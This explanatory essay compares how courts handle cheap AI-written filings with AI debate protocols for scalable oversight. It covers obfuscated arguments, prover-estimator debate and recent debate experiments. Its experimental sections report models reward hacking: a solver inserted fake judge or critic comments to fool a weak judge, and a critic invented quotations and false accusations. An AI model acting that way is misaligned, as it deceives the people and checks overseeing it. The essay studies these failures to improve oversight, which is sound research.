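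The 70 documents also show that fewer than four a month can strain a court. An AI agent could write that many in a few minutes, but the judge and the other side then have to work out what is wrong with each one. A Florida judge quoted by RumbergerKirk wrote that explaining why something that sounds right is wrong usually takes more work than handling a traditional appeal by someone without a lawyer.

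Many people can't file at all if they need a lawyer's signature. Nan Zhong, for example, couldn't find a lawyer to take his case against the universities. Bans may also affect people whose disabilities make writing difficult. In May 2026 a Florida appeals court banned another self-represented litigant and ruled that the Americans with Disabilities Act didn't entitle him to use AI (Perez, *Florida Panel Says ADA Doesn't Entitle Pro Se Filer To Use AI*, 2026). He had filed misleading arguments and false citations, so the ruling is weak evidence of how courts would treat someone who needs AI to write an honest brief.

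### "An unlimited audience"

A judge can also accept a filing but spend less time answering it. In October 2026, Justice Susan Griffin of the British Columbia Court of Appeal wrote that judges "cannot provide an unlimited audience" to people who rely on AI for irrelevant submissions, and that judges won't always have time to explain at length why an AI-generated argument is baseless. According to *Courts 'cannot provide an unlimited audience' to AI filings* (Mach, 2026), she was deciding a civil case in which a self-represented party had told her he used AI, though she didn't identify any specific AI errors in his submissions in her ruling.

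Her approach leaves the court open to everyone and saves the time judges would spend writing long replies. But someone still has to read a submission to know that it is irrelevant. Short reasons also make it harder for the losing party to understand the decision or to see whether the judge missed a good point among the bad ones. An American agency can't take this approach, because it has to answer every significant comment on a proposed rule.

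### Neutral experts and special masters

Curl and colleagues suggest that judges make more use of two powers they already have. Federal Rule of Evidence 706 lets a judge appoint an expert, whom the parties pay. In the oven case, a neutral engineer could run every reasonable analysis of the fire data with AI and report all the results, so neither side could present only the one that helped it. The parties may still hire their own experts to attack the report, so the appointment won't end the contest. Relying on a neutral expert also gives one person a lot of influence. If the engineer is wrong, a party that can't afford its own expert has little chance of showing it.

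Rule 53 lets a judge appoint a special master, a neutral person who manages part of a case, such as discovery. A master could settle in one phone call an argument about AI review instructions that might otherwise lead to five motions. But at $600 an hour, 100 hours of a master's time costs $60,000, which is too expensive for a dispute over $100,000, though small in a $50 million patent case. When dividing the bill, the judge must consider each party's means and how much each is responsible for the need for a master. A company that caused most of the arguments could therefore have to pay most of the bill, and few other charges fall so directly on whoever escalates.

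### Should the rules loosen instead?

Abramowicz, by contrast, thinks courts should relax many rules that restrict access if litigation becomes cheap, since those rules exist partly because it is expensive. Some would adjust without reform because cost is already part of the test, as when a judge decides whether a discovery request is reasonable or how much process a government agency owes someone. Other rules depend on cost implicitly. For example, courts enforce most standard-form contracts partly because examining every term for fairness would take too much litigation.

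He suggests that judges say so openly now. A judge who upholds a harsh contract term could explain that reviewing such terms costs too much for the sums involved. A later court could then point to lower costs and decide differently. He makes a similar proposal for summary judgment, where he thinks judges already weigh the cost of a trial without admitting it. If they admitted it, more cases could go to trial as legal services became cheaper.

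Some laws would need to change at the same time. American copyright law normally lets an owner claim at least $750 for each infringed work, however small the loss, which makes more sense if owners rarely sue. If owners could use AI to find and sue everyone who reposts a photograph, that minimum would be far too harsh. Abramowicz also worries about the long criminal sentences that some legislatures set to help prosecutors obtain guilty pleas, because prosecutors who could take more cases to trial might actually obtain those sentences.

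A more basic difficulty is that cutting lawyers' fees doesn't cut the cost of judges. Suppose a trial costs the parties $40,000 and the public $15,000. If AI cuts the parties' bill by 99%, the total falls 72%, from $55,000 to $15,400. If the parties then spend all their savings on more litigation, the total doesn't fall at all. Abramowicz expects more trials particularly if judges also become more productive, so his proposal depends on judges' time as well as lawyers' fees.

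His argument still supports the common objection that restrictions fall hardest on people who have only just gained access to the courts. Curl and colleagues warn that banning AI or making it harder to sue would sacrifice poorer litigants' access to justice. Gizmodo's *Random People Armed With AI and No Lawyer* quotes a federal judge in Minnesota, Patrick Schiltz, who calls AI-generated lawsuits "an existential threat to the federal courts". The article replies that a lawsuit is often the only weapon people with little power have. In Law360's *ChatGPT Suit Points To Ups And Downs Of Pro Se AI Use* (2026), the legal scholar David Engstrom says that licensing protects people from bad legal services but can also protect lawyers' incomes. A rule that a lawyer must sign every filing could do the same.

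The defendants in these lawsuits, who may be small landlords or bakeries with three employees, also have a fair complaint. In Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*, a partner at Seyfarth Shaw says disability claims cost far more to defend when the plaintiff uses AI and has no lawyer, because such plaintiffs don't worry about the cost or the time. *The Surge of Pro Se Plaintiffs* (2026) argues that AI redistributes inequality rather than removing it, since poorer litigants bear the risk of legal mistakes while courts and defence firms take on more work.

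A limit on what each side may file in a case addresses more of these concerns than a high fee or a ban on AI. It lets new plaintiffs sue, helps control the defendant's bill, and prevents a rich party from overwhelming a poor one with filings. It also fits Abramowicz's proposal, because courts can hold more trials only if trials stay cheap. But judges' time is still limited. A judge with 1,000 hours a year for trials can hold 100 ten-hour trials or 200 five-hour ones. The shorter limit gives another 100 pairs of opponents a trial, but the first 100 get half as much time.

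## What do AI debate protocols assume about the debaters' computing power?

AI debate is also designed for a judge with too little time. It is meant to let people supervise AI systems on work that is too long or too hard for a person to check, such as a 100,000-line program. During training, someone has to tell the system which of its answers were good. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two AI systems argue over the answer while a person only picks the winner.

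### Following one line of argument

Both debaters see a question, and each gives an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which of them gave more true and useful information. Training rewards each debater for beating the other.

In an example from Irving and colleagues, two debaters argue over the best holiday for a traveller. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. If Alice then switched to Hawaii, she would lose, because she would be admitting that Bali beats Alaska. A full comparison of holidays would be a huge tree of points and replies, but the judge follows only one branch. If both debaters always make their best move, that branch is enough to show which answer is better. Similarly, a beginner can watch one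 game of Go and tell from the score which player is probably stronger.

Debate works only if it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues say this has to be tested by experiment in any particular setting, but they also give a mathematical case in which it is true.

Suppose Alice says that there are 78,499 prime numbers below one million, which is one too many. The judge can check whether a single number is prime but doesn't have time to check a million. Bob asks Alice how many of the primes are below 500,000 and how many are above. The true counts are 41,538 and 36,960, so if Alice's two numbers add up to her total, at least one of them must be wrong. Bob points to a wrong one, and Alice has to split that half in two and give a count for each part. After about 20 rounds they are arguing about one number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. If all of Alice's counts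 had been correct, Bob could not have pointed to a wrong one.

The number of rounds grows slowly, and the judge's job stays easy. A debate over how many primes there are among numbers of up to 300 binary digits would take about 300 rounds. But to play well, the debaters need to know the true counts, and even the best method that Irving and colleagues cite would take around 10⁴⁵ steps, too many for any real computer.

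Complexity theorists call a judge "polynomial-time" if the judge's work grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. Irving and colleagues proved that such a judge can decide any problem in the class PSPACE by watching two perfect players debate. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a feasible amount of memory, however long it takes. Examples include working out who wins from a given Go position when the number of moves is limited, and predicting the state of a simulated system after an astronomical number of steps. Irving and colleagues treat the result as an analogy and don't expect trained AI systems to solve everything in PSPACE.

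### How little the judge has to read

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, asked how much of a debate the judge needs to look at. In their main method, Alice writes out an entire computation as a circuit, a network of simple logic gates, and gives the value at every gate. Bob names one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's choice, the gate's output and its two inputs. For a circuit with s gates, that comes to at most

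log₂(s) + 3

bits, or about 23 for a million gates. Most of those bits go on reading which gate Bob chose.

They proved that the judge needs only O(log n) queries for any problem that debate can decide efficiently, where n is the length of the input and each query reads one bit. Squaring the length of the input therefore only doubles the number of queries. Brown-Cohen and colleagues put the number at around 20 for an input of one million bits, which is close to the minimum for a question whose answer depends on every bit. If checking the debate takes a circuit with n² gates, their formula gives about 43. Both numbers are small, but a person reading arguments in English would have to take in far more than 43 bits.

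The result limits how much the judge must read but not how much the debaters must compute, because it assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. This assumption is harmless for a circuit with a million gates, since Bob can recompute every gate on a laptop. But for a hard position in Go, the debaters would need to know who wins before they could choose their moves. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the judge can still read so little when the debaters have limited computing power.

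### A flaw that neither side can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported a problem from debates between people. The dishonest debater could often make an argument that both sides knew contained a mistake, although neither could find it. Barnes and Christiano called this an obfuscated argument.

The simplest example again uses prime numbers. A computer can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors. One test uses the fact that dividing 2ⁿ⁻¹ by any odd prime n leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2¹⁴ by 15 leaves a remainder of 4, so 15 can't be prime. More reliable versions of this test work quickly on enormous numbers.

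Now suppose someone multiplies two secret primes of about 300 digits each, and Alice claims that the result is prime. She splits the range of possible factors in two and says that there is no factor in the lower half and none in the upper half. Both debaters have run the quick test, so they know that one of these claims is false, but Bob can't tell which. If he always could, he could find the factor by halving the range about a thousand times. If he guesses, his chance of choosing the right half every time is about 1 in 10³⁰⁰.

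This example depends on factoring being hard. In July 2026, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues wrote in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* that no polynomial-time method for it was known. A fast method would invalidate the example, but Barnes and Christiano never thought that prime numbers would be the real problem. An honest debater could explain to the judge that failing to find a hidden factor means little because factors are hard to find, whereas a mistake in a short proof should be easy to find.

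The researchers worried more about ordinary subjects, because they could build obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had been studying. The dishonest debater picks a sub-claim that would probably be true if the answer were right and would have about an even chance of being true if the answer were wrong. The debater then defends that sub-claim the same way, and so on. Eventually the argument contains enough plausible false premises to support almost anything, and even the debater doesn't know which premises are false.

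The judge can't easily tell such an argument from an honest one. Suppose a dishonest argument has 1,000 steps, one of which is false. If the judge checks ten steps at random, there is a 99% chance that all ten are correct. Bob can say only that each step has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, and a dishonest Bob can say the same when Alice's argument is honest. Honest arguments in the physics debates were also long. Barnes and Christiano show two that had more than 20 steps when only partly written out. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single step to favour the honest side.

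Experts often know things that they can't prove to an outsider step by step. A fire engineer may recognise from experience that a simulation of the bakery fire has gone wrong, without knowing which of its thousands of calculations is at fault. Barnes and Christiano concluded that when the honest debater has limited computing power, the judge can essentially trust only conclusions that the debater could verify with that power. This reduces debate from the complexity class PSPACE to the much less ambitious class MA, in which one party writes down a complete proof of reasonable length and the judge checks it, using some random sampling.

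### Writing everything out

The first fix is to ban short arguments about things that nobody can check. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes *doubly-efficient debate*, in which Alice has to write out every step of her reasoning in a form that a person could check. Bob reads all of it and points to one step, and the judge checks only that step. Alice can no longer make a claim about half of all possible factors in a single sentence, because she would have to write out a check of each one, and she doesn't have the computing power to do that.

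If the complete argument has T steps, the honest debater's work is roughly T times the logarithm of T. This is enough even against a liar with unlimited computing power, because the liar's written argument must contain a step that is wrong in itself, which the honest debater can find by reading.

Human judgments are often uncertain, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give a version of the protocol that uses probabilities. Suppose an AI system reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, and has to leave out any study with a clear flaw. Alice excludes one study and predicts that three quarters of human raters would call it flawed. If Bob objects, raters judge the study, and Alice wins if the share who call it flawed is close enough to three quarters.

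This version requires a limit on how fast small errors add up. If the probability of each human judgment shifts by no more than some small amount, the probability of the final conclusion may shift by at most K times that amount. The number of human judgments needed then grows with K² but not with the length of the argument. As written, the protocol still requires roughly 20 million judgments on the disputed step even when K is 1, because the purpose of the proof was to show that the number doesn't grow with length. The debaters must also be able to predict human judgments very accurately.

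The biggest burden is writing the argument out in full. An AI system may have learned shortcuts that let it answer in a million steps, while an explanation that people can follow takes far more. If the explanation takes the square of that number, it has a trillion steps and costs $1 million at an invented price of $1 per million steps. If it takes the cube, it costs $1 trillion.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post about this work, explains why researchers would like to go back to expanding only part of the argument. Suppose Alice's reasoning has 1,000 steps that only an AI can follow, and each expands into 1,000 steps that a person can check. Writing everything out takes a million steps. If Bob could choose one of the first 1,000 and have Alice expand only that one, they would need 2,000. But this brings back the problem of obfuscated arguments, because Bob may not know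 which of the first 1,000 steps is false.

The post considers letting Bob test whether Alice knows what she claims to know. In the factoring example, Bob could multiply two primes himself and ask a fresh copy of Alice whether the result has a factor in a certain range. If the copy confidently gives the wrong answer, Bob can reveal the factor and discredit Alice. But for some problems nobody can write a realistic question whose answer they already know, and the copy could also reply that it doesn't know. The post doesn't claim that this idea works in general.

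### Asking Bob for probabilities

In prover-estimator debate, Alice, the prover, splits her claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each is to be true, but doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice then picks a sub-claim she thinks Bob has misjudged and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this on smaller and smaller claims until a person can judge one directly. Alice also earns rewards when she correctly predicts that Bob's new estimates will contradict his earlier ones.

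Suppose Alice has hidden one false sub-claim among ten, and neither debater knows which it is. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice has to challenge one of these estimates, but the sub-claim she picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is probably off by only ten percentage points. If she hides another flaw in the same way in the next round, his error shrinks to about one point. Alice's reward depends on the size of his error, so she gains little from hiding a flaw she can't find herself.

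Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest Bob can beat a dishonest Alice on average with computing effort comparable to hers, though "comparable" allows for a large gap. In their proof, the upper limit on Bob's work grows at least eightfold with each extra sub-claim in a split. For a split into ten, that factor alone is about a billion, so they assume that the number of sub-claims in each split is a small constant. The proof also shows only that a good enough Bob exists. It constructs him using a procedure that requires the right answers in advance, so training would have to find him another way.

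A true claim wins only if Alice can give it a stable decomposition, a split into sub-claims where small errors in the parts don't overturn the whole. A split is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong, however the errors are related. If the conclusion needs all of its q sub-claims to be true, ρ is q. An early version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong. According to the corrected version of July 2026, three of the paper's authors found and fixed the mistake.

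The protocol can stop false claims without assuming stability. Alice loses if she has only a fragile argument, even if her conclusion is true. Rejecting fragile arguments is a sensible way to err in safety work, but it excludes many correct arguments, including most long mathematical proofs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a computer check the mathematical parts and using debate for claims that rest on a lot of imperfect evidence.

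### Checking a robust argument at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same kind of problem. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims and says which are true. If Bob shows that her conclusion is too sensitive to small errors, she loses at once. Otherwise, he picks one sub-claim at random and the debate continues on that sub-claim.

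Suppose everyone agrees to accept a claim if a majority of 99 published papers are correct and support it. Alice says that 66 of them do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a one in four chance of catching a false statement. If he makes ten independent random checks, the chance that he catches none is less than 6%.

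If Alice says that only 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, a single mistake could overturn the majority. One random check may have only a 2% chance of finding that mistake, and Bob would have to check all 50 papers to be sure. The protocol instead lets him reject the argument as too sensitive to single errors. Alice then loses even if she is right about all 50 papers, unless she can find a less sensitive argument for her claim.

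Li and colleagues measure this sensitivity with a quantity called fractional block sensitivity. Bob gives each sub-claim i a weight tᵢ of zero or more, so that for every set B of errors that would overturn the conclusion,

Σ tᵢ ≥ 1, adding over the sub-claims in B

The sensitivity ρ is the smallest total weight that satisfies this rule. Bob then picks each sub-claim with probability tᵢ/ρ. If Alice's conclusion is false, the sub-claims she got wrong are enough to overturn it, so their weights add up to at least 1. Bob therefore picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ. In the example with 66 papers, each gets a weight of 1/17, and ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. With 50 papers, each gets a weight of 1, and ρ is 50.

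A claim that needs every part to be true can still be robust by this measure if it has few parts. If the bakery has to prove a defect, a cause and a loss, ρ is 3. A proof with 1,000 necessary steps has a ρ of 1,000. Splitting the proof into ten parts, each of those into ten, and each of those into ten again doesn't lower ρ, because the sensitivities of the three stages multiply to 1,000.

The same multiplication makes deep debates expensive. With d rounds, Bob's chance of catching a false claim in one debate can fall to

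1/ρᵈ

If ρ is 4, the chance of a catch in one three-round debate is 1 in 64, so 191 repeated debates give at least a 95% chance of a catch. This is still far less work than checking all 970,299 claims at the bottom of a tree that splits into 99 at each of three levels. But with ten rounds, the chance per debate falls to about one in a million, and a 95% chance of a catch takes about 3 million debates, each ending in a human judgment. At a minute per judgment, a judge working 1,000 hours a year would need about 52 years.

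Li and colleagues proved that no other protocol that uses human judgment only by asking people questions can do much better on arguments this sensitive. Their protocol also has stronger guarantees than prover-estimator debate. Whatever Alice does, the chance of being caught holds for each false claim, not just on average. An honest Alice always wins if she can answer all her sub-claims and has a sufficiently robust way to split them.

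### Does a robust argument need two debaters?

In this protocol, Bob only calculates the weights and makes a random choice, so he doesn't need to know which sub-claims are true. A fairly simple program might be able to do this. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, go further and drop the second debater. They object that debate needs two equally capable systems, one of which tells the truth, and that training may not produce such a pair.

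In their main protocols, a single AI system convinces the judge that it has carried out a computation correctly. The protocols assume that the answer would stay the same even if some small fraction ε of the human judgments in the computation were wrong, so the judge can check a random sample of those judgments instead of all of them. Other mathematical checks make it hard for the AI system to change its claims after learning which judgments the judge has picked. In the most efficient version, the number of human judgments needed grows only in proportion to 1/ε.

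The version that uses cryptography is safe only against a dishonest debater with limited computing power, because one with unlimited computing power could break the cryptography. Limits on computing power therefore protect the judge in this version, whereas in the original debate proposal they were a weakness because they stopped the honest debater from finding flaws.

Chen and colleagues cite a proof that a single system can't replace debate for every computation that depends on outside judgments. If one wrong judgment could change the answer, the judge may have to check every judgment. Their protocols for robust computations also need a full description of the computation at the start, while Li and colleagues let Alice choose how to split her claim as the debate goes on.

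### Cheap labour isn't unlimited labour

If AI labour becomes nearly free, debaters can do far more work, but they remain computationally bounded. For example, if the price of checking one step falls by 99%, from ten cents to a tenth of a cent, a debater can check 100 times as many steps on the same budget, but still not an unlimited number.

| What Bob has to search | Cost at 10 cents a step | Cost at 0.1 cents a step |
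|---|---|---|
| A written argument of 100,000 steps | $10,000 | $100 |
| A written argument of 10 billion steps | $1 billion | $10 million |
| 2¹⁰⁰ possible factors, one by one | about $10²⁹ | about $10²⁷ |

The lower price makes the first search routine and the second affordable for a large company, but it makes no practical difference to the third. A hundredfold price cut lets Bob search a hundred times as many candidates, but Alice can cancel that by doubling the range seven times, and writing "no factor in this half" takes her almost no effort whatever the size of the range. Better methods can still help, since a clever way to factor numbers would avoid the search altogether.

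Equal budgets keep the two sides comparable. The proof for prover-estimator debate measures Bob's effort by how many times he has to run something like Alice's strategy. If both computing budgets grow a hundredfold, Bob can still run it as many times as before. If only Alice's budget grows, each run takes a hundred times as much computing, and he may no longer have enough for an adequate reply.

Other protocols are less sensitive to such a gap than the simple contest model of a lawsuit, where only relative effort matters and a side that pays $500 for work that costs its opponent $5 wins only about 1% of the time. In doubly-efficient debate, the honest side wins against any opponent if it has enough computing power to write or read the full argument. An honest Bob in the protocol of Li and colleagues needs even less, though an honest Alice can still lose if she doesn't have enough to work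 out her own sub-claims. In these protocols, cheap labour helps most by letting more honest debaters do the work required.

Supervisors could deliberately give the debaters unequal computing budgets. A comment under *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that in many tasks, such as finding the best option, a debater who works longer finds a better answer. Supervisors could run the debate twice, giving the larger budget to Alice the first time and to Bob the second, and distrust any answer that changes. This wouldn't expose the hidden prime factor, because extra work barely helps Bob until he can do enough to find the factor.

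## What have debate experiments found, and what do courts add?

Theorems about AI debate assume that the debaters play well and that the judge gets simple questions right. Language models and people often do neither, so researchers have run real debates to test whether they help judges reach better answers.

### Debating a story the judge can't read

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues gave two copies of a language model a science-fiction story and a question about it with two possible answers. Each copy defended one answer. The judge couldn't read the story, but a tool marked which of the debaters' quotations came from it. Each debate had three rounds and at most 900 words. For comparison, some judges heard from a single AI adviser, which argued for the wrong answer half the time.

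| Judge | Correct with no help | With one adviser | With a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |

An AI judge that could read the story got 92.5% right, so a debate was still a worse guide than the evidence itself.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on nine tasks, including maths and logic. Debate worked better than a single adviser on all of them. But when the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate helped it little or not at all compared with answering alone. Lawsuits involve both situations, since some documents start out in one party's files and others are available to everyone. The early experiments mostly support debate as a way to bring out hidden evidence.

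When the stronger model could choose which side to argue and chose the wrong one, weak judges noticed far more often in a debate than with a single adviser. In a debate, they also doubted the model somewhat more often when it was right.

### Judges who check and judges who summarise

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) again used tasks where the judge sees the whole problem. One model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a critic said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker model judged the answer. The score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers, so a judge can't do well by approving everything.

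For three of the five pairs of models, adding a critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points compared with letting the solver defend its answer unopposed, mainly because the judge approved fewer wrong answers. In these pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two pairs, which showed no gain, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's claims instead of testing them. When there was no critic, one of those judges did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts, compared with only 16% to 31% when there was one. The two differences between the groups of pairs occurred together, so the experiment can't show which one mattered.

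On the programming problems, replacing the critic with a second adviser didn't close the gap, so the benefit didn't come simply from giving the judge more to read. Rebuttals made no measurable difference. The critic was free to agree with the solver, and *When does debate help a weak judge* acknowledges that this format isn't adversarial. The critic's role was closer to a court-appointed expert's than to an opposing lawyer's.

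### Training against a fixed judge

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train AI systems. Training is a harder test of debate because the debaters can learn the judge's weaknesses. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a model on competition maths problems while a weaker model, which stayed fixed throughout training, judged its answers.

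When the solver, Alice, had no opponent, she learned to fool the judge. By 60% of the way through training, almost all her solutions contained text that posed as comments from the judge or a critic. The judge approved more and more of her answers even as fewer of them were right.

The researchers then added a critic, Bob, who earned whatever Alice lost. The judge stayed reliable for much longer. Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without Bob, and stayed close to that peak. Training with the answer key reached 77.3%. The gain from adding Bob is small, but the stability is valuable because nobody can tell when to stop training without an answer key.

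The researchers also weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Bob then mostly bluffed. He made up quotations from Alice's solution, falsely claimed that she had misread the problem and wrote in capitals, and the judge often believed him. When Alice could reply, her accuracy rose almost to the level she had reached with the normal judge and no reply. Her replies were also full of capitals and accusations, so the extra round improved the answers without making the debate more honest.

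### What the judge and debaters already believe

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, collected judgments from 507 people and more than 75,000 from AI models. The questions covered little-known science and technology, and about half of the people started with a false belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among those with a single adviser. However, the debate group had more room to improve because it started about ten points lower, and 57.6% isn't far above a coin toss. Small groups whose votes were weighted by confidence did better, going from 45.8% to 65.3%.

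Results for AI judges varied. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while the much smaller Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The paper's title is therefore too sweeping. Most of the AI judges also started with far fewer mistakes to correct than the people did.

In an earlier experiment, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), Carro, Mester and colleagues recorded how four models answered 145 moral and other subjective questions before the debates. All four won more often when they defended the side they had favoured. But when another AI compared single arguments, it rated arguments against the models' own views as clearer and more relevant. The questions have no agreed answers, so the experiment can't show whether the judge decided correctly. If models are more persuasive when they argue for what they believe, that helps the judge only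 when their beliefs are correct.

### More effort with the same judge

To learn how nearly free labour affects debate, researchers need to increase the debaters' effort while keeping the judge the same. Most of the 2026 experiments don't do this. Carro and colleagues changed the judge and kept the same debater model. Elasky and colleagues changed the format. Kenton and colleagues kept the judge fixed but trained the debaters, which changes their skill rather than the amount of work they put into each question.

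The closest tests use best-of-N, in which a debater writes N arguments and submits the one that a model rates most persuasive. A law firm with AI could do the same with its briefs. If the contest model with merits is right, equal extra effort by both sides cancels out, so a judge who is right 76% of the time stays at 76%. A rise in accuracy would mean that extra effort helps the side arguing for the truth more than it helps the other side.

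Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, while more persuasive advisers made it less accurate. However, much of the difference in persuasiveness came from using different models, not from writing more drafts. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained debaters on similar story questions. According to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk about this work, debate was the only format in which stronger AI debaters made the judge significantly more accurate.

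In Kenton and colleagues' 2024 experiments, by contrast, going from one draft to four made debaters more persuasive but barely changed the judge's accuracy, as the contest model predicts. The judge may also need training. *GPT-3.5 judges can supervise GPT-4o debaters in capability* reports that accuracy rose with the debaters' skill when the judge was trained in the task, but no debater raised an untrained judge's accuracy above the baseline of judging blind.

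Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of n optimization* (2026) comes closest to testing this question, because it varies each side's effort separately. For each of 28 problems, a model wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and up to 20 replies to each critique, at a cost of about $500 a problem. The researchers could use these to work out what would happen if either side submitted the best of several attempts to the same judge.

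On programming problems without a critic, giving the solver more attempts made it win more often but be right less often. Adding an ordinary critic reversed the fall in accuracy. The researchers detected no further gain from letting the critic pick its best of ten attempts, though they warn that noise could hide a small one.

Kenton and colleagues found otherwise in preliminary training runs, where a critic that didn't learn was no better than no critic. Both results could be right, because training may teach a solver enough to get around a critic that never changes, just as months of legal practice teach a lawyer more than writing twenty drafts of one brief. None of these experiments has let both debaters do a hundred times more work on questions whose answers even the experimenters would struggle to check.

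### A burden of proof

Courts have long dealt with opponents who exaggerate and hide things, so debate designers may be able to borrow some of their rules. In a civil suit, the plaintiff normally loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. A debate could likewise treat any argument as unproven if the judge can't check it.

Suppose an AI system gives 1,000 answers, of which 700 are right. The judge can confirm 350 of the right answers and expose 150 of the 300 wrong ones, but can't check the arguments for the rest. If the judge accepts the answers it can't check, it approves 850, including 150 wrong ones. If it rejects them, it approves only the 350 it confirmed and rejects the other 350 right ones.

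The second rule would be harsh in court, where people with true claims they can't prove get nothing. It does less harm in training because, as Elasky and colleagues point out, rewarding a wrong answer teaches a model bad reasoning, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. But the system may learn to avoid important questions whose answers are hard to prove.

A critic can also abuse a burden of proof. In the training runs in *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy* (2026), the critic learned to attack every solution in strong language, complaining for instance that it "fails to meet the standard of a complete proof". A weak judge then rejected more and more correct solutions. Courts limit this tactic by giving defendants burdens of their own. For example, a defendant who says that a claim came too late usually has to prove it. A debate could require the critic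 to name a particular step that fails, or an input that breaks the program. That works for ordinary mistakes but not for obfuscated arguments, whose flaws the critic can't find.

### Reading the opponent's notes

In several of these experiments, each debater reasons in private before it speaks. Letting Bob read Alice's private reasoning would be the equivalent of discovery in a lawsuit. It would take far less work than discovery between companies, because the designer already has both sides' reasoning and no lawyer has to check it for confidential advice.

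Alice's notes might reveal a lot. When Kenton and colleagues told her to give wrong answers, she sometimes gave herself away with remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". But if her notes could make her lose, training would probably teach her to leave such remarks out, much as executives learn to phone rather than email. The designer could reduce this pressure by opening the notes only in a sample of debates that don't count towards anyone's reward. None of the experiments here tested a right to inspect the notes. Such a right also couldn't expose a mistake that Alice doesn't know she has made.

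### Punishing lies

Telling a debater to be honest doesn't seem to be enough. Kenton and colleagues normally instructed Bob to confirm correct solutions, but rewarded him only when Alice lost. He attacked her just as much as a version of Bob told to attack. The update on debate games proposes a large penalty for critiques that the solver can show to be spurious, though the researchers hadn't yet tried it.

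Suppose winning is worth 1 and a made-up quotation raises Bob's chance of winning by 20 percentage points. If a program catches 90% of made-up quotations, Bob loses on average by using one when the penalty is above about 0.22. If the judge catches a subtler but equally helpful lie only 5% of the time, the penalty has to exceed four times the value of winning. The designer of a debate can set a penalty that high, but a court can't collect a huge fine from someone with no money.

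High penalties would also silence critics who are right but careless. In one of Arcadia Alignment's published examples, a program relies on a guessed formula for the average length of a random walk. The critic tests the formula on a walk that starts in the middle of three points in a row and has to reach both ends. It notes that the formula gives six steps, claims that the true answer is four, and convinces the judge completely. The critic is right that the program is wrong, but the true answer is five, because the walk takes one step to reach the first end and an average of four more to reach the other.

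Penalties therefore suit claims that a computer can check exactly, such as whether a quotation is genuine. Khan and colleagues' tool already checked quotations without any penalty, and it would have shown the weakened judge which of Bob's quotations were invented.

### Word limits and charges

Length limits have the most experimental support of all the legal rules. In early runs without a limit, Kenton and colleagues' critic wrote longer and longer attacks and soon won almost every time, because the judge favoured long answers. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this, but they also kept Bob from explaining subtle errors properly. Page limits cause the same problem in complicated lawsuits.

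The right number of turns seems to depend on the task and the judge. Rebuttals added nothing in experiments by Elasky and colleagues. In those by Kenton and colleagues, a reply helped only the weakened judge. In Arcadia Alignment's tests, replies improved accuracy on programming problems and puzzles but reduced it on formal proofs.

A penalty for each word would let a debater write more when the point is worth it. Unlike court fees, it wouldn't favour the richer side, because it is subtracted from a reward and both debaters can start with the same amount. Kenton and colleagues penalised only words over the limit, and the penalty grew with each extra word. Penalising every word could favour false accusations, though, because an accusation like "She misread the question" takes four words and disproving it may take a hundred.

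The designer could instead charge for each of the judge's checks and have whoever turns out to be wrong pay. Suppose Bob gains 1 if he asks the judge to check a step and it is false, and loses 0.25 if it is true. He should ask only when he thinks the step has more than a 20% chance of being false, which saves the judge from pointless checks. But in a long obfuscated argument no single step looks that doubtful, so he would never ask. The charge would have to be far smaller to get him to ask, and then it would save the judge hardly any time.

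### Showing the discarded arguments

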